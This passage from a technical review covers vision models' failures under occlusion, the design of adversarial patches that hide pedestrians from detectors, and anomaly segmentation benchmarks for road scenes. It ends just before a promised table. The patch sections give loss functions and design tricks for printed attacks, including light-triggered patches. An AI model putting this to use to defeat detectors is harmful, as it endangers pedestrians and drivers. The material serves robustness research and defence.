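Swin is much worse than people at recognising objects through holes. Kassaw and colleagues drew grey grids and slanted lines over objects to imitate fences and foliage, and compared these patterns with solid grey boxes that hid the same share of the object. With solid boxes at high occlusion levels, Swin was about as accurate as people. When grids and lines hid 70% to 90% of the object, Swin fell behind people, and the gap was about 9 points wider than with solid boxes.

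A second experiment suggests why. The researchers covered objects with regular patterns of small grey squares of different sizes. Squares up to 4 pixels wide lowered Swin's accuracy, relative to people's, much more than squares 8 or 16 pixels wide. Swin cuts the image into tiles of 4 by 4 pixels. In a chequerboard of single pixels that hides half of the object, every tile contains eight object pixels and eight grey ones, so no tile is clean. If the squares are 16 pixels wide and line up with the tiles, half of the tiles are clean and the network can largely ignore the rest. Attention maps from a similar transformer fit this explanation. However, each experiment collected only 250 human answers, from five people, and the grey patterns lack the colour and texture of real leaves.

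### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Current detectors find nearly all fully visible pedestrians but still miss many who are mostly hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele et al., 2026) trained the detector YOLOv8x on KITTI. It missed 3% of the visible pedestrians in the test images and 27% of the largely occluded ones. Its boxes were more than 10% too short for 15% of the largely occluded pedestrians it found, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Errors may be more common in other places. A detector trained on KITTI scored an AP of 0.88 on KITTI's test images but only 0.45 on street scenes from Lagos.

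Newer detectors that accept any object name as a text prompt have a different weakness. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested them in a simulator by placing a named grocery item, such as a can of soup, behind an increasing number of other food items. The target was visible in every scene with three items in the way, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. Grounding DINO's average confidence stayed at 0.40 throughout. Two other models, OWLv2 and SAM 3, became less confident, but the share of their detections that landed on the target fell from 100% to zero.

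The same thing happened in real video. In 138 frames where less than 30% of an object's usual area was visible, Grounding DINO reported the object in 99%, but 94% of those boxes were in the wrong place. Some of these answers were correct in a sense, because another object of the same kind was in view, but they are still errors for a robot that has to grasp one particular can or a car that has to track one particular child. High confidence therefore doesn't prove that the detector has found the intended object.

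Onyenweaku and colleagues propose a better warning sign that needs no extra training. It compares two estimates of a pedestrian's distance, one from the height of the pedestrian's box and one from a separate network that estimates depth from the image. If a car hides the pedestrian's legs, the depth network measures the distance to the car, while the box still has the height of the whole person, so the estimates differ. In one example they were 13.6 and 20.8 metres. Given one heavily occluded and one visible pedestrian, the method picks out the occluded one about 91% of the time. It can warn a car about a person the detector has found, but it doesn't help with the 27% the detector missed.

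General-purpose chatbots that accept images also had trouble with hidden objects. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 of them with questions about 1,365 composed scenes with overlapping objects. All were much less accurate than humans, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning closed the gap. The test predates the models now in use.

### Dirt and water on the lens

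Dirt on the lens, unlike a van or a fence, is too close to be in focus. A speck of mud appears as a soft, dark blot much larger than the speck, and a water drop bends the light and distorts whatever is behind it. Both stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves, so they obscure one object after another. The results for smoke and grey boxes suggest that a dull blot should do less harm than leaves covering the same area, while a drop may add misleading shapes. This is only an inference, because the tests described above used occluders in the scene or pasted onto the picture, and their accuracy figures do not carry over to a dirty lens.

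### Which occluders fit inside the usual patch sizes

A pedestrian who fills the full height of a 224-pixel image has a box 92 pixels wide, assuming CityPersons proportions. The 32-pixel square that proofs usually assume covers at most 5% of that box, a 64-pixel square covers 20%, and a 112-pixel square, the largest size in common use, covers half. The usual square therefore represents only the mildest occlusion levels, and even the largest cannot represent occlusion beyond 50%, where detectors fail most often.

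The real limit is tighter, because the patch region has to contain the whole occluder, not just the part in front of the person. A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs typically extends well past the pedestrian on both sides. Small occluders in front of distant people are the exception. For example, a litter bin that hides the lower half of a 60-pixel-tall pedestrian can fit inside a 32-pixel square.

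Kassaw and colleagues discarded any artificial box in IRUO that covered less than 5% of the image, so none would fit inside a 32-pixel square, which covers 2%. Their pasted objects took up a quarter of the image, the same area as a 112-pixel square. A square containing a fence must be at least as large as the part of the picture the fence crosses, even if the wires hide only a tenth of the pixels.

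## How adversarial patches work

Unlike occluders, adversarial patches are computed. A program pastes a pattern into many pictures, measures how close the model comes to the desired error, and adjusts the pattern's pixels without changing the model.

### The objective function

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would make a classifier answer "toaster" whatever else was in view. They chose the pattern

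p̂ = arg maxₚ E [ log Pr(ŷ | paste(p, x, l, t)) ]

The term paste(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the pattern p inserted at location l, after a random change t such as a rotation or a change of size. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class ŷ, here "toaster", for that picture. E is the average over many photographs, locations and changes, and arg maxₚ gives the pattern with the highest average.

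Using the logarithm favours patterns that work consistently across photographs. Suppose one pattern gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in one photograph and 1% in another, while a second pattern gives it 50% in both. The average probability is 50% for both patterns, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so the program selects the second.

Because of the averaging, the patch also works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration, a convolutional network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After someone placed the printed sticker next to the banana, the network answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. Because one pattern has to work on every picture, it must be much larger than a pattern computed for a single image. The patch threat model allows a new pattern for each image, so proofs under this model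 also cover universal stickers of the permitted size.

*AdvScene* computed patches with and without the random changes and tested both kinds in its reconstructed scenes. Patches computed without the changes had almost no effect from views other than the one they were computed for. Most of the benefit came from varying size, rotation, position and perspective. Patches computed with only blur, noise and compression had a success rate close to zero.

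### Smoothness and printable colours

For detectors, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it. Their program minimises a loss, a number that is low when the attack works well:

L = L_obj + β L_tv + α L_nps

YOLOv2, the detector under attack, gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a separate score for each class. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. The program targets the highest score because a single remaining box is enough to reveal the person.

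L_tv is the smoothness term, known as total variation. It compares each pixel p_ij with the neighbours below and to the right:

L_tv = Σ √( (p_ij − p_i+1,j)² + (p_ij − p_i,j+1)² )

On a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1, a chequerboard of single pixels scores about 13,900, while a black left half and a white right half score about 100. The term therefore steers the program towards broad areas of colour. These survive better at a distance, where a camera mixes neighbouring pixels and a fine chequerboard turns grey.

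L_nps sums each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. The weights α and β set how much the two extra terms count.

The evidence on how much these terms help is mixed. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the smoothness term from their attack. This weakened the patch against Faster R-CNN, whose AP under attack rose from 29.3% to 37.8%, but hardly changed SSD's AP. *AdvScene* found small gains from smoothness and no systematic effect from printable colours. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) forced the pattern into small areas of uniform colour while optimising it. Their best patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16.3% in digital tests, compared with 25.0% for the patch by Thys and colleagues.

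### Hiding, appearing and altering attacks

The three attack goals require different losses. Here, o is a box's objectness score and s(c) is its score for class c. A hiding attack lowers o, or the product o × s(person), for every box on the person. An appearing attack raises o × s(c) for a box where there is no object. An altering attack keeps o high for the boxes on a real object and raises the score of a wrong class above that of the right one.

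Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the hiding loss on photographs of pedestrians. The table gives the number of people YOLOv2 still found, as a percentage of the number it found without a patch.

| Patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.6% |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.5% |

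Lowering only the class score works poorly because the detector still keeps the box and can assign it another class. One patch, optimised to lower the product of the objectness and class scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it as one. This is a partial failure for an attacker who wants to hide, because a car may still brake for a misclassified object.

A drop in average precision (AP) can exaggerate how well a patch hides a person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which a patch pushed AP almost to zero although the detector still reported every person. The detector had split the correct box into several smaller ones, or shrunk it until its IoU with the true box fell below 0.5, but a car would still stop for such a box.

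Cao and colleagues count a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. They also changed the loss to the product of objectness, class score and IoU, because minimizing IoU alone only reduced the overlap to about 0.6 and left the confidence high. Although their criterion is strict for each person, they count a whole picture as a success if even one person in it is hidden. In some of their tests, this measure is higher than the conventional success rate.

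Appearing attacks make a detector report false objects, which can contradict the rest of the scene. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) tests whether neighbouring regions and objects fit together, and reports that false objects were easier to catch when they overlapped more with a real one.

### Why a patch can affect an object it does not cover

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) designed a patch to suppress detection of every object in view. Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch only to make a detector report a toaster, without affecting the rest of the picture. Lee and Kolter's patch covered 4% to 8% of the image, at random positions. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it reduced YOLOv3's mean AP over 80 classes from 40.9% to 7.2%. The patch must sometimes have covered an object by chance, but it was far too small to hide most of them.

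Fast detectors process the whole image in one pass and so learn to use an object's surroundings as evidence, according to *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019). A road, for instance, makes a car more likely. A patch elsewhere in the image can therefore mislead the detector by supplying false surroundings. Saha and colleagues used this to make YOLO stop detecting one chosen class, and found that restricting the use of context during training made the detector more robust.

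The choice of loss also matters. The earlier DPatch method trained the patch to make the detector report it as the only object. Lee and Kolter suspect that this loss is too easy to satisfy, because detecting the patch keeps it low even if the detector still reports the other objects. In their test, DPatch left mean AP at 26.8%, compared with 7.2% for a patch trained with a loss that directly rewarded errors on all the real objects.

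Distance within the scene limits a patch's effect. A printed patch in front of a webcam suppressed near objects more easily than distant ones. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to hide objects, and it failed against those the detector had found with high confidence.

### Why an optimised patch does more harm than an occluder

A patch hides as much evidence as an occluder of the same size, but it also adds the most misleading features the program could find. Tests with plain patches separate the two effects. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues pasted different patches onto objects in COCO photographs. The average AP over three detectors was 54.2% with grey patches, 56.3% with random noise and 28.3% with their optimised pattern. A photograph of a real toaster was also much less effective than the toaster patch by Brown and colleagues. Brown and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn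 to pick out the most conspicuous item because each training picture has only one label, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared natural and adversarial changes to image patches. They paired the vision transformer DeiT-small with the convolutional network ResNet50, and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. They trained both networks in each pair with identical settings because differences in training can change robustness considerably. DeiT-small classified 79.9% of clean images correctly, and ResNet50 classified 78.8% correctly.

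DeiT divides each image into 196 tiles. The natural test applied 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen tiles. The adversarial test replaced one to four whole tiles with patterns optimised for that image and network. The fooling rate is the share of images the network got wrong, out of those that both networks in the pair had originally classified correctly.

| Changed tiles | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
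|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 adversarial | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

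The transformers were more robust to corruption but less robust to adversarial tiles. For DeiT-small, a single adversarial tile covering about 0.5% of the image did more harm than severe corruption of the entire image. Corrupted tiles are only a rough substitute for occluders, since noise and blur leave some of the object visible, but the gap between the effects of adversarial and corrupted tiles is far too large to come from missing visual information alone.

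### Attention as the explanation

Gu and colleagues trace both results to the weights that attention uses to mix the tiles. The weight that tile i gives to tile j is

α_ij = exp(Z_ij / T) / Σₖ exp(Z_ik / T)

where Z_ij is a learned measure of how relevant tile j is to tile i, and T is normally 1. Corrupted tiles tend to get low weights, so the network largely ignores them. An optimised tile can obtain a very high Z and crowd out the others. For example, if one tile has Z = 8 and the other 196 entries (195 tiles and a summary entry) have Z = 0, that tile gets about 94% of the weight.

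The proposed remedy, Smoothed Attention, sets T above 1. With T = 2, the tile in this example gets only 22%. In tests at several values of T, the change made DeiT more robust and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean pictures.

Results from other networks support the explanation. Mixer, which uses the same tiles but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet's. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small neighbourhoods, was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and smoothing hardly helped it. A direct measurement gives less clear support. The pixel with the strongest influence on the output lay inside the adversarial tile far more often for DeiT-small (8.3% of cases) than for ResNet50 (0.17%), but for both networks it was usually outside the tile.

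### The dispute over alignment

In the main experiment, every adversarial tile lined up exactly with the model's grid, which a sticker on a real object would almost never do. DeiT-small's fooling rate fell to about 0.3% when Gu and colleagues moved a finished pattern by one pixel, and was about 8% when they moved it by exactly one tile. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) concluded that such patches were impractical in the physical world and trained a network to generate patches that work at any position.

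The one-pixel result is weak evidence about transformers in particular, because the pattern for ResNet50 failed after the same shift. Both patterns had been computed for a single position. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions off the grid, the fooling rate for DeiT-small was still 47.9%, so alignment with the grid makes the attack stronger but is not essential.

Shao's results confirm this for larger patches that have to work on many images and produce a chosen label. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the success rate was 6.7% with patches 48 pixels wide, 69.6% with 64 pixels and 97.1% with 80 pixels, which is about 13% of the picture. Printed patches also worked. Swin was easier to fool than ViT-B/16 at every size. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that Swin is robust, but both results can be right because the attacks differ so much in size and purpose. Neither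 network is safer against patches in general.

### Naturalistic patches and adversarial textures

Most optimised patches look like garish abstract art, so people might notice them. Naturalistic patches look like ordinary pictures instead. One method starts from a harmless image and limits how much each pixel can change. Brown and colleagues disguised their toaster patch as a tie-dye pattern in a similar way, and it kept much of its effect. Newer methods search only among pictures that an image generator can produce, and some use text prompts. *AngleRoCL* (2025) adds a learned element to the prompt so that the patches work from more angles.

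Restricting the pattern cannot improve the best achievable value of the objective, and it usually weakens the attack somewhat. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a naturalistic patch (NAP) with the unrestricted patch by Thys and colleagues. YOLOv3 had an AP of 34.9% with NAP and 13.9% with the unrestricted patch, and YOLOv8 had 25.5% and 16.2%. The results were closer on Faster R-CNN, at 42.5% and 39.4%.

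An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, so a camera can see it from the side or from behind. The objective is the same as for a patch, but the program has to simulate how the pattern wraps around a body or a car rather than just paste a flat square. For clothing, it also has to simulate how the fabric creases. Some textures are also naturalistic and resemble ordinary printed clothes.

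Covering more of the body does not guarantee a stronger attack. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes *Universal Physical Camouflage* as a set of several patches for one person. It was the weakest method in the comparison by Yan and colleagues, with AP between 48.6% and 64.2%, but they used existing photographs and so did not test how the patterns perform as a person turns around. Adversarial clothing has defeated some defences trained against square patches.

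### Transfer between models

Patches optimised on a substitute model are often weaker against the real target. Bagley and colleagues optimised patches on YOLOv2 and tested them digitally on other detectors. The table gives AP in per cent, with each detector's output without a patch counted as 100.

| Detector | Random noise | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Patch with uniform colour areas |
|---|---|---|---|
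| YOLOv2 (used to optimise) | 92.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 91.9 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7 | 74.1 | 62.4 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88.4 | 80.7 | 78.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| DETR (transformer) | 77.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 |

The patches transferred well to the smallest YOLOv5 model, but on the largest they lowered performance by only 8 to 10 points more than noise did. They transferred so weakly in front of a real camera that Bagley and colleagues left those results out.

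Optimising a patch on several models at once helps it transfer to other detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and it reduced the AP of SSD, which they had not used, to 32.1%, compared with 56.9% for a grey patch. Replacing Faster R-CNN with SSD during optimisation lowered SSD's AP to 21.0%, so knowing the target still gave a clear advantage. Yan and colleagues attacked confidence, box position and non-maximum suppression together, and AP stayed below 45% for every pairing among eight detectors. Both papers tested transfer digitally, and neither gives success rates for printed patches on detectors not used in optimisation.

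Transferring patches to different images is also hard. Cao and colleagues point out that researchers usually optimise patches on pictures about 600 pixels wide, while driving datasets have images of 1,200 pixels or more in which pedestrians fill a smaller share. They added empty borders to some training pictures to imitate this. With patches optimised on YOLOv2, their method, which also used the new loss, completely hid at least one person in 47.7% of driving images, compared with 35.9% for an earlier method.

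### Distance, angle and light

*AdvScene* attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. The table shows how often a vision transformer gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
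| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no result |

Success fell sharply beyond three metres, but angle had no consistent effect. Steep angles almost eliminated the attack at close range but gave the highest success rate in the table between one and three metres, which *AdvScene* does not explain. The usual digital approximation, which warps a flat patch and pastes it into a photograph, predicted 59.9% success for close, steep views, but the printed patch succeeded in only 0.2%.

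Patches also weaken with distance in tests on detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's AP under attack from a printed patch rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at two to nine metres and up to 45 degrees to either side. The effect generally weakened with distance but jumped unpredictably, and some patches still worked at extreme angles.

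Researchers have tested lighting less systematically. Bagley and colleagues kept it constant in their laboratory tests, and *AdvScene* did not vary it. In Shao's digital tests, the patch kept more than 80% of its success on ViT-B/16 after its brightness range was halved, and shifting its colours made almost no difference. These changes do not reproduce glare or a shadow across part of the patch.

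*SwitchPatch* (2025) describes patches that are harmless until a trigger appears, such as a nearby traffic cone or the beam of a coloured torch. If an inspector tested a light-triggered patch in ordinary light, the detector could work normally.

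## Finding unknown objects in road images and video

An unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the road, can mislead a model even if it carries no optimised pattern. To find such objects, researchers compute an anomaly score for each pixel, which measures how poorly the pixel fits the known classes.

### Why the model gives a wrong name or none

Most of this research uses semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The usual training set is Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities with 19 classes, such as road, car and person. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score z for every class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

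p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The 19 probabilities always add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these". Suppose a pixel on the mattress has raw scores of −2 for car, −6 for person and −7 for road. Ignoring the other classes, softmax gives "car" a probability of 97.6%. Scores of 8, 4 and 3 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities therefore don't show that all three classes fitted badly. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a real case in which a network labelled a tiger on the road "person" with high confidence.

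Training encourages a detector to miss unfamiliar objects. Annotators draw boxes only around objects on the class list, and training normally treats everything else as background. If mattresses are not on the list and one appears in a training photograph, the detector learns to return no box for it.

### Scores from low confidence

The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class probability. The mattress pixel above scores only 0.024, so it looks normal. A pixel on the border between a car and the road, with a probability of 50% for each, scores 0.5 and looks more anomalous. This method therefore misses unknown objects that the network confidently misclassifies and raises false alarms along the outlines of familiar ones.

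Using the highest raw score instead solves part of the problem, because scores of −2 and 8 are easy to tell apart, but it does not help at borders, where neither class scores highly.

### Scores from rejection by every class

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, start from a network called Mask2Former, which first proposes regions and then classifies each region as a whole. For region n, it outputs a probability P_n(k) for every class k and a membership value M_n between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A pixel's total vote for class k is

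L_k = Σₙ P_n(k) × M_n

In training, each class tends to end up with its own region proposal. Nayal and colleagues checked this by switching off all proposals except the one for a given class. Accuracy barely changed for most classes, although it fell for rare ones such as trains and buses. Each proposal thus works roughly like a separate yes-or-no test for one class, and a pixel that fails all the tests probably belongs to something unknown. Their score, RbA ("rejected by all"), is

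RbA = −Σₖ tanh(L_k)

where tanh is a function that turns a positive vote into a number between 0 and 1. A score closer to zero means a more anomalous pixel.

A simplified network might have three proposals, for road, pavement and car, each with a class probability of 0.9. If the mattress pixel has memberships of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, its votes are 0.09, 0.045 and 0.09. Their tanh values are 0.0898, 0.0450 and 0.0898, which add up to about 0.22, so RbA is about −0.22. The table compares this pixel with two ordinary ones.

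| Pixel | Road vote | Pavement vote | Car vote | 1 − highest vote | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mattress | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.22 |
| Border of road and pavement | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.84 |
| Middle of the road | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.72 |

If only the highest vote counts, the border pixel's score falls halfway between those of the road and the mattress. RbA adds the two moderate votes, so the border scores as normal as the road.

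*Maskomaly* (2023) applies a similar idea to a trained Mask2Former without further training. Every pixel starts with an anomaly score of 1, and each region that the network classifies confidently lowers the score of the pixels inside it. The method then adds evidence from a few proposals that tend to respond to unusual objects.

### Scores from comparison with text

A third approach describes the known classes in words. In July 2026, Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, added such a comparison to the Maskomaly score. Their program also needs no training:

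1. It takes the region that Mask2Former proposes for the road, traces its outline and fills it in.
2. It looks for gaps, which are areas inside the outline that the network did not assign to the road.
3. It cuts out each gap and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP measures how similar the cut-out is to 19 descriptions such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
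4. If one known class gets a probability above 80%, the program treats the gap as a familiar object. Otherwise it sets the anomaly score there to 0.99.

The third step has the same forced-choice problem, because CLIP also uses softmax. Suppose a cut-out of the mattress has similarities of 0.24 to "car", 0.21 to "truck" and 0.20 to "person". CLIP normally multiplies these by about 100 before applying softmax, so "car" gets 94% and the program does not report the mattress. Yan and Elger therefore also tested general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". If that description has a similarity of 0.26, the probability of "car" drops to 12% and the program reports the mattress.

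The method depends on details of one trained network. For instance, it always uses the twentieth proposal for the road, but a retrained network could put the road in a different proposal. An object at the edge of the road may also dent the road's outline instead of leaving a gap inside it, and then the method can detect the object only through the Maskomaly score.

### Real and pasted objects in the test sets

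*Lost and Found*, by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), was the first public collection devoted to small hazards and lost cargo on roads. It contains 112 videos from 13 locations, with 37 types of obstacle, such as pallets and balls. Nine of these types appear only in the test videos. Later users found that the set also counts children and bicycles as hazards, although both are known classes in Cityscapes.

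Pinggera and colleagues detected the obstacles without a class list. They used two cameras side by side and tested whether each small image area better fitted a flat road or an upright surface. The method found obstacles only 5 centimetres high at 20 metres, with few false alarms. Depth could in principle also distinguish a printed pattern on the asphalt from a mattress, which may not be possible from a single camera image.

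Fishyscapes, the benchmark by Blum and colleagues, combines real photographs from *Lost and Found* with artificial scenes. A program creates the artificial scenes by pasting cut-out objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes onto Cityscapes images and adjusting their colours. This provides many examples with little effort, but a method can score well by detecting traces of the editing.

The results from 2019 suggest that some methods did so. One method measured how rare the network's internal numbers were compared with those from training images. It reached an average precision (AP) of 78.9% on pasted objects in March. In June, Blum and colleagues used new objects and made the pasting more realistic, with motion blur and glare, and the AP fell to 41.9%. On real photographs it was 4.3%. A network with an extra class for unlabelled areas improved from 52.9% in March to 56.8% in June, so the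 June images were not harder for every method. The drop on real photographs also has other causes, since the objects there are much smaller and the streets look different from those in Cityscapes.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, used only real photographs and divided the problem into two tasks. The task in RoadAnomaly21 is to find objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes anywhere in the image, while the task in RoadObstacle21 is to find anything on the road that a car could hit. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, point out that a fallen tree, for example, is familiar vegetation in an unusual place, so it is an obstacle but not a new category.

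| Test set | Annotated images | Unknown objects | Share of pixels they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,104 | real, placed on roads | 0.12% (test part) |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,030 | pasted | about 2.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 375 | real, relabelled | 0.23% (validation part) |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | real, in photographs from the web | 13.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | real, on roads, some in snow or at night | 0.12% |

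Each of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21 shows a different scene, and together they cover 26 types of object. Larger sets often contain many frames of the same scene. Chan and colleagues keep the test labels private so that nobody can tune a method to them. They also warn that good results do not certify a system for real roads.

### False alarms at a fixed detection rate

Testers compute AP as they do for boxes, except that they sort pixels by anomaly score. Random scores get an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 but 0.3% on Fishyscapes' real photographs. AP values from different test sets are therefore not comparable.

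The second standard measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. The tester lowers the alarm threshold until 95% of the anomalous pixels exceed it, then measures the share of normal pixels that also exceed it. Even an FPR95 of 1% can mean many false alarms. An average RoadObstacle21 image has about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. At that rate, the program marks about 2,400 obstacle pixels correctly and 8,100 road pixels wrongly, so 77% of the marked area is harmless road.

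Both measures count pixels, so one large object can outweigh dozens of small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. An object counts as found if its overlap with the marked area, measured much like IoU, exceeds a limit. A marked region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on real obstacles. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of objects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false regions.

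A method can score well on pixel measures and still miss many obstacles. On RoadObstacle21, the best method in the 2021 test had an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%. With an overlap limit of 0.5, however, it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and marked 158 false regions, for an F1 of 55.7%.

### Results on single images

The next table shows results that Yan and Elger collected for Fishyscapes' real photographs and for RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images. Some of the methods, including RPL+CoroCL, use outlier exposure, which means training on scenes with pasted objects that stand in for unknown ones.

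| Method | Outlier exposure | Fishyscapes Lost and Found: AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | no | 6.0% / 45.6% | 20.6% / 68.4% |
| Maskomaly | no | 17.2% / 35.7% | 73.2% / 28.9% |
| RbA | no | 61.0% / 10.6% | 78.5% / 11.8% |
| Yan and Elger, with general descriptions | no | 75.0% / 11.2% | 75.6% / 28.9% |
| RbA | yes | 70.8% / 6.3% | 85.4% / 6.9% |
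| RPL+CoroCL | yes | 70.6% / 2.5% | 71.6% / 17.7% |

The road-aware method has the highest AP on the Fishyscapes photographs, where small objects lie on the road. But at 95% detection, it mislabels more than four times as many normal pixels as RPL+CoroCL does. It barely outperforms Maskomaly on RoadAnomaly, whose objects are larger and more varied. The general descriptions raised its AP on the Fishyscapes photographs from 67.4% to 75.0% but left the false positive rate unchanged.

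Much of RbA's advantage over softmax comes from the underlying network. Using the highest vote from the same Mask2Former gave an AP of 77.3% on RoadAnomaly, close to RbA's 78.5%. The RbA formula mainly reduced false alarms, from 16.9% to 11.8%. When Nayal and colleagues replaced the transformer that extracts the image features with an older convolutional network, RbA's AP fell to 21.6% and its FPR95 rose to 90%.

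Outlier exposure can make a network worse at recognising familiar objects. Nayal and colleagues largely avoided this by adjusting only 0.21% of the network's parameters. The network's mean IoU on the known classes fell from 82.25% to 82.20%, whereas another method, PEBAL, reduced it to 75.3%.

### The elephant in the room

A detector that reports an unusual object can still fail if that object disrupts its detection of other objects nearby. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted a picture of an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room. The detector had learned the class "elephant" from COCO, so the elephant was out of place but not unknown.

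To measure the effect, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. The objects were not optimised to cause errors. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes for the original objects with those from the unedited image and averaged the overlap. A missing object or a changed class lowered the average. The average fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of the positions. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object overlapped none of the original boxes.

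As with occluders and patches, one cause of these errors is that neighbouring areas affect the detector's features. In one edited image, YOLOv3 labelled a partly covered cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label, but blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box as well did. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Non-maximum suppression may spread errors further, because if the pasted object removes one box, a second box that the first had suppressed can reappear.

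Sharp edges around the pasted object may contribute too, so the percentages could differ for real objects. Even so, an alarm for a mattress would not restore the detection of a pedestrian that was lost because of the mattress.

### Combining video frames

A program that scores each frame separately does not use what it found in earlier frames. As the car moves, an obstacle's size, blur and lighting change slightly, which can push a score near the threshold above it in one frame and below it in the next, so the program repeatedly detects and loses the same obstacle.

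*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measures this flicker with a score called video consistency. It takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip and computes the share that the program marks in every frame. Suppose an obstacle covers the same 100 pixels in three frames, and the program marks 80 of them in each frame but only 50 of the same pixels in all three. The consistency is then 50%, although each frame looks good on its own. A program could get a perfect score by marking the whole road as an obstacle, so the paper combines this score with the same measure for the background and calls the result VC*.

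They also built two video methods. The first, CC-SAM2, uses SAM 2, a segmentation model that stores features and masks from earlier frames. SAM 2 combines these with features from the current frame to draw new masks, which it stores for the next frame. Rai and colleagues left SAM 2 unchanged and trained only an added component that draws one mask per known class. The anomaly score is high where even the best-fitting class has a low value.

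The second method, HM2F-Video, processes several frames together so one region proposal can follow an object through the clip. It scores each pixel as 1 minus the highest vote.

They compared these methods with eleven existing ones. The table shows some of the results on *Lost and Found*.

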